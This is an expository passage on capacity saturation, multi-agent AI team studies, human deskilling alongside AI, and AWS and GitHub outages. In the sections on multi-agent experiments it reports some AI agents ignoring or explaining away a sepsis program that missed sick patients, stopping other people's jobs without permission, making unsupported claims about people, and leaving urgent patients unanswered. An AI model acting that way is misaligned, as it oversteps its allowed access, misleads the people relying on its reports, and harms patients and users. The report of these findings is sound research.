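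Teams accepted more missed sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only one with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1. In a second task, where a news recommender had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points. Good results from a single agent did not reliably predict how a team would do, and neither did a team's good results on another task.

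Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Programmer agents often finished their own part and never ran the complete program on real patient data. When an agent in a team discovered that the program missed sick patients, it was less likely than an agent working alone to fix the problem, and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

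The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety, or requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. It helped more when the manager either named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, or wrote a safety document for everybody before dividing up the work.

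| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, percentage points of sepsis cases caught | Share of gain explained by testing, finding and fixing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The figures combine all five models, and the gain from group chat was not statistically significant. The last column compares each gain before and after allowing for whether any agent tested the complete program, found harm and tried to fix it. The safety lead seems to work by making sure some agent does these things, while the document seems to make every agent more cautious in its own part.

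The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from transcripts, and the researchers told it beforehand how well each program had performed. It had to support every judgement with a quotation, but knowing the results may still have influenced it. On the news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The study also used only Claude models. A lead also helped in another kind of work, in which teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised them above the single agent's score.

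No agent in these experiments ran out of time or other resources, so the experiments are about coordination. Each agent did its own part adequately, but the result was still worse, which resembles what Woods calls working at cross-purposes. The safety lead worked because one agent could see the whole and was allowed to act on what it saw. Reviewers could also see the whole to some extent, but they could only send work back to its author.

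### Agents that share something scarce

Saturation becomes relevant when agents compete for a resource that runs out. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent served a different person. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The figures below are averages for Claude Opus 5, as a share of the best possible result.

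| Setting | What was scarce | Coordinator | Team whose agents could communicate | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing | A shared budget smaller than demand | 64% | 30% | Sharing under saturation |
| Software release | Time on testing machines before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Sharing under saturation |
| Clinic | Appointments on a full calendar | 84% | 71% | Sharing under saturation |
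| Group orders and bookings | A spending cap or a price to divide | About twice the team's rate | – | Mainly coordination |

The shared computing budget is the clearest example of what happens when nobody sets priorities. Between four and 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight. In one example, their requests totalled 288 million units of text processing against a budget of 100 million. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and from 66 to 10 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. The jobs and budgets differed between team sizes, so size may not be the only cause.

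Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba took capacity from others by stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Stephens and colleagues saw this defensive strategy in hospitals, but here runs with such interference usually achieved more than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the agents stopped less important jobs. The people whose jobs were stopped or shrunk might still have been dissatisfied, and other agents would have had little reason to trust the ones responsible.

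Adding an agent that only directed the others improved results at every team size. When the researchers told this agent to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did even better, but the largest teams did not. In the software release, Opus 5 teams that knew the order of priority did about as well without a leader as teams that had one.

The clinic resembles the intensive care units that Cook and Stephens studied. Every appointment was taken, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine patient and finding them a new time. When Opus 5 agents failed to get an urgent patient seen before the deadline, they had usually booked a later day to avoid moving anybody. Sonnet 5 agents more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. Missing information was only part of the problem, because at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the facts in 80 per cent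 of the failed cases where facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

Better instructions removed the gap. The researchers told agents to book urgent patients on the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' 84.3 and 74.2 per cent. The coordinators had not received these instructions, so the comparison does not show that a team is better. The agents could already make room for urgent patients but needed to know that they were allowed to rearrange the calendar, much as hospital staff need to know which patients they may move.

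More communication did not always help. Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without direct messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent on comparable runs), because agents could still read shared patient notes. In the group orders, the problem was timing. A request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent had it in view at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. The researchers repeated runs in which Opus 5 teams had ignored a request. The teams honoured the request in 46 per cent of runs repeated unchanged, and in 73 per cent when a rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

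Agents also gave one another unreliable information. Another model flagged agents for making unsupported claims about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' runs with group orders, though the researchers did not check its ratings against human ones. This could be serious in a network near saturation, because neighbours rely on each other's reports when deciding whom to help. In the clinic, when agents running on one of the OpenAI models had no direct messages, some stopped responding, and at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients in the scenarios with scattered facts called back and got no answer.

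All these settings were short of capacity from the start or soon after, so they show how agents share limited capacity but not whether they prepare for a shortage. To test whether agents prepare, researchers would have to begin with capacity to spare, increase demand gradually and record when agents first asked for help or gave something up. They could then compare teams that acted early with teams that waited.

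The experiment with two servers also shows that agents can waste capacity even when they all have the right information. In another version, Ezaki and colleagues told the last nine agents that a request to server A had succeeded. Server A could take six more jobs and server B two, so eight of the nine could finish. When the researchers also explained that server A would stay available, every Anthropic agent chose it. Six jobs finished, three failed, and server B went unused.

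Each choice looked reasonable by itself, but the agents had all received the same information and responded in the same way. An agent that expected the other eight to choose server A would have had a two-in-three chance of success there and a guaranteed place on server B. If each agent had independently chosen server A with a probability of 75 per cent, about 7.4 jobs would have finished on average. Ezaki and colleagues produced some of this variety by giving each agent a different number, without telling it how to use the number. With two of the models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, requests then spread across both servers and more jobs finished, even though each server's overall share of the choices was about the same as when all the agents in a group had the same number.

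## Studies of whether people keep the skill to take over

When a machine reaches its limit, the neighbour who steps in is often a person who used to do its job. Automation can weaken this backup in two ways. A company may keep too few people, as the insurance company did with its two-person team, or keep enough people but give them so little practice that they become slow or make mistakes.

The second loss doesn't show on a staff list. Five people who need seven and a half minutes for each hard case can clear 40 an hour. If lack of practice stretches each case to 12 minutes, they can clear only 25, the same number the storm brings in the insurance example. Hiring more people would make up for slower work, but it wouldn't help with a kind of case that nobody on the team can recognise any more.

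The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from "never-skilling", in which a novice never becomes good. To detect deskilling, researchers need to test experienced people before and after they start using a machine. To detect never-skilling, they need to compare people who learn with and without a machine.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

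In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the system switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

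| Period | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

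The centres' workload changed as well as their use of AI. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that hurried or tired doctors may have found less.

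The results on AI days are compatible with this explanation. Even with the system's help, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI, but so would a general loss of attention caused by AI, and the study cannot separate the two. The steepest fall was at the centre that began with the highest rate, 39.7 per cent, and unusually high figures tend to drop back by themselves.

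The study is even weaker evidence of a lasting loss of skill. In the second period, the doctors did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the system was off, which would be a change of habit.

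Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group did significantly worse in the last phase than in the first.

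This result doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Polish and Norwegian findings may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped and could get used to working alone again. The Polish arrangement is closer to a sudden takeover, where the person who steps in was relying on the machine until it failed. A skill that returns after a few weeks would help only in a long outage.

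*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Other studies suggest that AI can leave skill intact or improve it. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at it improved faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six people.

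### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 Boeing 747 pilots to fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still steer by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the aids off.

The 16 pilots had more trouble with tasks that required them to keep track of the flight. When they navigated without the flight computer, an older method that none of them ever practised, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one completed the exercise without a recorded error.

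The researchers also switched off the automatic failure warnings and made one altimeter give a wrong reading. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. The skill that had suffered most was therefore the one pilots need when they have to take over from automation in a confusing situation.

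Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who flew without automation, so the experiment can't show that automation caused the errors. They cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to a set standard and then stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and similar skills deteriorated significantly. Attention may also matter, since pilots in Casner's simulator who more often reported thinking about something other than the flight made more navigation errors.

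Hand flying can also become less precise. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. These findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. Airlines do not assign pilots to long-haul work at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

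*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study for the US transport department, compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for six to 12 months and eight who had been away for one to two years. Knowledge of how the autopilot, flight computer and related systems interact seemed to fade more easily than other knowledge. Crews need that knowledge to work out which system to turn off, as Woods's accident cases showed. Time away did not fully explain the decline. The results are tentative because the groups were small.

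Pilots may not notice that their manual flying skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but performed all five below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. Woods's last statement predicts this kind of overconfidence, which also matters to neighbouring units because they may be counting on a reserve that is smaller than its owner thinks.

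### Learning a skill with AI help

The causal evidence is stronger for learners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. More than half had at least seven years' experience, but none had used the programming library Trio before. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and one group could ask an AI assistant for explanations or complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

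The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 27-point quiz, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

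Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
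| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Access to AI was randomly assigned, so it probably caused the lower average score. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway, so the study does not show that asking such questions protects learning. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had just learned, not what they would remember months later.

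Other experiments tested people after a delay. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes one by Barcaui with 120 people. Those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test after 45 days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41 per cent of students who had used AI could not recall any line of their own code at the second of two tests, compared with 4 per cent of those who had worked alone.

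AI help does not always cause this harm. The same review cites trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, in which AI help reduced later unaided performance mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved students' essays but had no detectable effect on how much they learned. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had used a code generator did as well without it as beginners who had not, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. They had modified code by hand between uses of the generator, which may have given them enough practice.

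Records of everyday practice show a similar split. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that it links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests. The study is observational, and contests that forbid AI may select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it.

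### Capacity as a stock that practice renews

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, offers a model of what could happen over longer periods. Adaptive capacity is a stock z between 0 and 1, which changes at the rate

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here s, also between 0 and 1, is how much people still diagnose problems, test ideas and correct errors themselves. The first term is what practice adds, with strength η, and the second is what disuse removes, with strength ρ. The factor (1 − z) makes further gains smaller for people who are already very capable. When γ is above 1, people with little capacity left also gain little, because they lack the mentors, routines and basic knowledge that make practice productive.

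With η = 8, ρ = 1, γ = 2 and s = 0.5, the gain equals the loss when z(1 − z) = 0.125, so z is about 0.15 or 0.85. A stock that starts above 0.15 moves towards 0.85 and stays there, while one that starts below 0.15 shrinks towards zero.

| Practice, s | Stock holds near | If it starts above about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Below 1/3 | Falls towards zero | No starting level is enough |

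Reducing s from 0.50 to 0.40 removes a tenth of the full stock. A smaller reduction, from 0.35 to 0.30, eventually reduces the stock to zero. A company that cut practice in small steps might see mild effects several times and then lose the skill altogether.

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured η, ρ or γ for a real team. With η = 4, the value used in Battu's own figures, the threshold for s rises from a third to a half. Also, s is not a share of working hours, so a threshold of a third does not mean that a manager should schedule manual work one day in three.

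In the model, removing the machine also may not bring the skill back. If the stock has fallen to 0.10 and the company restores s to 0.5, practice adds 0.036 per unit of time while disuse removes 0.050, so the stock keeps shrinking. To reverse the decline, the company would have to retrain people until the stock was above 0.15, or raise s to about 0.6.

This trap depends on the assumption about γ. If γ were 1, with the other values unchanged, a stock with s at 0.3 would settle near 0.71, and a team could recover from any level above zero. The assumption seems more plausible for organisations than for individuals. A doctor who has become careless may recover quickly, but a hospital whose last good teacher has retired may not. Battu expects mentoring to raise η, which links the two kinds of loss. If staff cuts removed mentors and halved η from 8 to 4, a team with s at 0.4 would lose all its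 capacity instead of holding at 0.75.

Battu allows that AI can raise people's capacity, s, as well as reduce it, for instance by asking users for their own diagnosis before giving an answer. Battu also proposes a direct test, in which teams reach the same level of AI use by different routes and then face a new kind of problem without AI. If the teams performed equally well despite their different histories, there would be no need to treat capacity as a stock.

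### The cost of staying in practice

Scheduled manual work is the most obvious remedy. *Flying the Needles* recommends that long-haul pilots also fly short-haul routes or switch between the two more often. The link between recent practice and accuracy supports this, but the study did not test such a schedule. Practice also has to include the skill that is fading. Casner and colleagues warn that steering by hand while a computer shows each movement to make probably does not maintain a pilot's skill at reading instruments.

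They recommend practising diagnosis and navigation more often, in flight or in training, and cite evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain these skills. Rehearsing a few known failures may not be enough. Seven of their 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings, but these pilots handled the simulated failures no better than the others. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* suggests continual refresher training and teaching pilots to assess their own skills.

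Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade report, calls simulator training alone insufficient. It also reports that pilots avoid flying by hand on ordinary flights because they fear triggering alerts in their airline's flight-data monitoring. An airline that wants its pilots to practise would have to accept some less precise flying and make clear that it will not punish them for it.

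Practising without AI takes time and can make results worse while it lasts. On one task in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students took 11.4 minutes on average without AI and 5.9 with it. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 7.6 more patients per 100 when they used AI. If they worked without it one day in five, they would find polyps in about 1.5 fewer patients per 100 overall. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from AI, so working without it would do their patients little harm. Manual practice may therefore worsen results most for less experienced people, who still have the most to learn.

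Practice disrupts regular work less when a team has spare staff. At the insurance company, four people and a machine are busy only 31 per cent of the time on a normal day. If each person spent ten minutes an hour on practice cases, they would be busy 48 per cent of the time, and they could stop practising when a storm came. The same practice would raise a two-person team's load from 62.5 to 79 per cent and noticeably lengthen its queue.

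Staff could practice on old claims with known outcomes, settling them without seeing the machine's answer. The results would also show how much skill the company has in reserve, which everyday work with AI may not show. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they later did alone. If the insurance staff's average time for a hard claim rose from seven and a half minutes to ten, the manager would know that four people could clear only 24 an hour, one fewer than a storm brings.

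## Outages in software services that use and serve AI

Large internet services depend on automation for almost all routine operation, and engineers take over when it fails. Each service is a *layered network*, in which units depend on one another within and across levels. A messaging app may need a database, the database needs a system that looks up addresses, and all three need people who can repair them. After a big outage, the company often publishes a detailed report, so outsiders can follow how the failure spread between layers.

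Companies write these reports about themselves and choose which events to cover. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, promises a public summary only for failures with broad and significant effects on customers. A fault that automation repaired within seconds doesn't qualify, so these reports leave out such recoveries, as aviation accident files do.

### A fault in AWS's automation

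An outage at AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, and lasted about 14 and a half hours. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that it crippled the messaging app Signal for hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

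Programs find DynamoDB through address records, which point to the machines that can accept requests. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan for these records. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the others can continue if one fails.

That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main record, a second Enactor had installed a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote this with its old one. The second Enactor then ran a routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one now in use. This emptied the record and left every Enactor unable to install another plan.

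A fourth Enactor would not have helped, because it would have relied on the same outdated check. The fault needed two Enactors, so the redundancy that protected the system against a broken copy also made this failure possible. The sequence of events was outside the Enactors' competence envelope, although they had not run out of computing power, and people had to repair the record by hand. AWS describes a timing error between conventional programs and does not mention AI as a cause.

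### Why recovery took longer than the repair

Engineers found the cause after 50 minutes and restored the record after two hours and 37 minutes. Other services took almost 12 more hours to recover.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | Automation empties DynamoDB's address record |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the record |
| 4:14 am | Engineers slow incoming work and begin restarting the lease managers |
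| 5:28 am | The managers again hold leases on all servers |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover between load balancers |
| 10:36 am | New virtual computers again get network settings at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | EC2 recovers fully |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual computers. Its management program holds a *lease* on each physical server and has to renew that lease every few minutes. Renewal depended on the DynamoDB database, so the leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Virtual computers already running kept working normally, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

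When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers at once. The attempts took so long that they expired before finishing, and the managers put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

As an invented example, suppose a manager processes 100 attempts to renew leases a minute, whether they succeed or fail, and an attempt fails if it isn't complete within five minutes of joining the queue. If 2,000 attempts join together, the first 500 succeed. The manager reaches each of the other 1,500 too late and sends it to the back of the queue, where it waits another 15 minutes and fails again. The manager stays busy but renews no more leases. Engineers could renew the remaining 1,500 leases in 15 minutes, without extra computing power, by emptying the queue and admitting at most 400 attempts at a time.

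Saturation destroyed capacity in this case, which makes it worse than the backlog at the insurance company, where the two people still cleared 16 cases an hour however long the queue grew. AWS had no established procedure for it, and engineers tried several remedies before they slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which emptied their queues.

The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual computers. EC2 could start these computers, but many had no working connection at first. Load balancers, which share requests among machines, run automatic health checks and remove any machine that fails. Because the settings arrived late, the checks alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers kept removing healthy machines and returning them. The extra checking also overloaded the health-check system, and automatic failover then took more capacity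 out of service. Engineers switched off the failover, which brought the healthy machines back.

In Woods's terms, the load balancers were working at cross-purposes with the rest of the network. Removing a machine that fails its health check makes sense when a few machines fail and the others have spare capacity, but not when the health checks are wrong.

AWS's support website had a related weakness. Its designers had set it to bypass the account system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the account system instead responded with invalid data, so the website locked out legitimate customers who wanted to report problems.

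AWS has since disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it fixes the fault. It also plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, and to restrict incoming work according to queue length.

### How much of GitHub's load comes from AI agents

GitHub, a Microsoft company, stores code for software developers and runs automatic tests on it. In October 2025 it began to expand its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided to design for 30 times its current scale. In a post that April, GitHub said the main reason was a rapid change in how people build software, and that work with AI agents had accelerated sharply since the second half of December. It did not estimate how much of the load came from agents.

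Figures on pull requests, which are proposals to change a project, allow a rough check of how much growth came from agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 17 per cent of pull requests in March and more than 40 per cent in September. Agents drafted 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. This implies a total of about 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September, so agents started at least 55 per cent of the additional pull requests. The number of other pull requests also grew, perhaps by as much as 85 per cent, and AI may have helped people write some of those too.

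A count of commits (saved changes to code) gives a much smaller share for an earlier period. According to AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026), weekly public commits rose from 27.7 million in late September 2025 to 57.8 million in mid-March 2026. Commits from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 180,000 to 2.6 million. That rise was only 8 per cent of the total increase. All AI coding tools together made about 5 per cent of public commits in March.

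The two counts cover different periods and activities, and AI-written code isn't always labeled. Neither count measures computing load. One pull request can involve code storage, tests, search, notifications and several databases, and an agent that repeatedly runs tests may use far more of these than a person. Agents are probably a major cause of GitHub's growth, but the public figures aren't enough to calculate their share of the load.

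AI also added load indirectly. In a March post, GitHub described an outage on 9 February in a database that handles logins. New versions of two popular apps were mistakenly sending more than ten times as many read requests, and the load rose as users updated. Two days before the outage, GitHub had also released a new AI model. To get it to customers quickly, engineers had set stored user settings to refresh every two hours instead of every 12. The database coped over the quiet weekend, but on Monday the combination of the usual peak traffic, the updated apps and another model release overwhelmed it. GitHub lacked switches precise enough to block only the harmful traffic.

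### GitHub's outages in August 2026

Monthly commits grew from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. If they kept doubling every four months, they would reach ten times their starting level in about 13 months and 30 times in about 20, so even the larger expansion plan would last less than two years.

GitHub (2026) reports five incidents in August. Three of them show different ways of running out of capacity.

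On 6 August, a routine software update briefly removed some capacity at one site. Traffic moved to the other sites and pushed them past their limits, much as in the cascade models. The incident lasted ten hours and 42 minutes. Recovery slowed when a fault assigned outdated jobs to the machines that run tests, which got stuck retrying them.

On 17 August, traffic reached a new peak and a component that handles network connections failed to scale up. GitHub's automatic scaling rules took account of the main service but not this component. At the peak of the outage, about 20 per cent of requests to the website and its programming interfaces failed, according to GitHub's status report.

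The incident of 26 August lasted two hours and 50 minutes and affected GitHub Actions, the service that runs tests and other jobs when code changes. A burst of events arrived during the daily peak, when a shared database was already near capacity. The database saturated, and jobs failed to start or waited far too long. Engineers switched to a standby copy, which helped only briefly. They then limited the rate of incoming events by hand, but at first set the limit slightly too high to protect the database. After lowering the limit, they restored the flow in small steps, checking the database at each one.

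GitHub had no automatic *circuit breaker*, a control that restricts incoming work when a system shows early signs of stress, and now plans to add one. It attributes the incident to infrastructure that had not kept up with the growth of Actions and with peak load. Neither GitHub's August report nor *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* attributes any of the overload to AI agents. The April post makes a link plausible, but it would be wrong to cite these outages as a measured effect of agents.

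GitHub gives two durations for the outage on 17 August. Its monthly report says seven hours and 35 minutes, starting at 13:40 UTC, and its status report says seven hours and 47 minutes, starting at 13:28. Both end at 21:15. StatusGator, a monitoring company, reports in *GitHub outage on August 17, 2026* (2026) that it detected the outage at 13:35 and that GitHub publicly acknowledged it at 13:40. StatusGator also detected 789 signs of trouble across many services that month, and the providers never acknowledged 636 of them. Some of those may have been minor or false, and StatusGator has an interest in the comparison because it sells early warnings.

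Monthly totals don't reliably show a trend either, because a short delay and a ten-hour outage each count as one incident. GitHub reported ten incidents in April, six in June, eight in July, five in August, two in September and eight in October. InfoQ (2026) also describes an independent tracker that recorded disruptions that GitHub's status page did not always show. The companies' reports are most convincing where they admit something embarrassing, such as the missing circuit breaker. Readers have less reason to trust them on how many smaller failures occurred, or on whether the main problem was growth rather than earlier decisions to spend on something else.

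### Patching flaws that AI has found

A series of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether they had a single cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the FAA's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. By 17 November, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had also had problems.

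The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said its outage did not stem from AI or agents. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update.

AI contributed indirectly to at least one outage, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AI had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install fixes. Clayton said some systems, including at the NSA, did not restart as expected after being patched. The NSA said only that its network was offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

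A shared strain, such as hurried patching, can make outages more frequent even if each has a different immediate cause. Suppose outages large enough to make the news occur independently, at an average of four a week. By chance, about 11 per cent of weeks, or nearly six a year, would have seven or more. If hurried patching raised the average to six, that share would rise to 39 per cent. Even then, no outage would have triggered another, and an investigator who examined each one separately might find seven different faults. The November cluster is therefore weak evidence of an AI effect, but the lack of a common fault does not rule one out.

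The strain is easier to see in the work of the people who write the corrections. Willison (2026) quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg's team was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day on average. The AI-assisted reports were also much better than before, and their descriptions were long and detailed. Better AI therefore increased both the number of reports and the work each one required, because a good report needs a correction and can't be quickly rejected like a poor one. Stenberg wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours.

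This work should reduce later surprises, because attackers can no longer use the flaws that the team corrects. But the team has to find the hours now, while the benefit comes later and goes mostly to curl's users. AI could write more of the corrections, but Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was not yet quite as good at creating patches as at exploiting bugs. As long as that remains true, known flaws can accumulate faster than people correct them.

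### Whether language models relieve saturation or add to it

The engineer Lorin Hochstein does not expect AI to make services more reliable. In *Life comes at you fast* (2026), a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, he argues from GitHub's growth. He has no inside knowledge of the company but is confident that it can't handle this growth just by adding machines. It probably has to redesign parts of its system, which takes time even with AI. Meanwhile the service runs close to its limits and fails more often. Engineers then spend their time on outages, which delays the redesign and allows more outages.

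Hochstein concludes that large language models are poorly suited to reducing the risk of saturation and more likely to add to it. He also cites Anthropic's Claude Code, which had been available less than 99 per cent of the time over the previous 60 days, equivalent to more than 14 hours of disruption. An Anthropic developer had linked the company's earlier problems to unexpectedly fast growth in demand.

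These examples support the claim that AI adds load, but they are much weaker support for the claim that it can't relieve saturation, and the post gives no separate argument for that. A successful online game would also bring a service more traffic than it had planned for. And because Hochstein is writing about outages, his examples would leave out any case where an AI agent noticed a growing queue at night and prevented an outage by correcting the cause.

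The best reply concerns the time a redesign takes. Some AI agents could already complete software tasks of about 12 human hours in early 2026, as METR's tests showed. If demand doubles every D months and a redesign takes T months, a service needs enough capacity at the start to handle this multiple of its current load:

m = 2^(T/D)

When D is four months, as at GitHub, a service needs capacity for four times its current load to get through an eight-month redesign, but only twice its current load for a four-month one. Agents that cut the redesign from eight months to four would therefore halve the capacity GitHub needed at the start. They might also bring in more traffic, which would shorten D. If D and T both fell by half, the service would need the same starting capacity as before.

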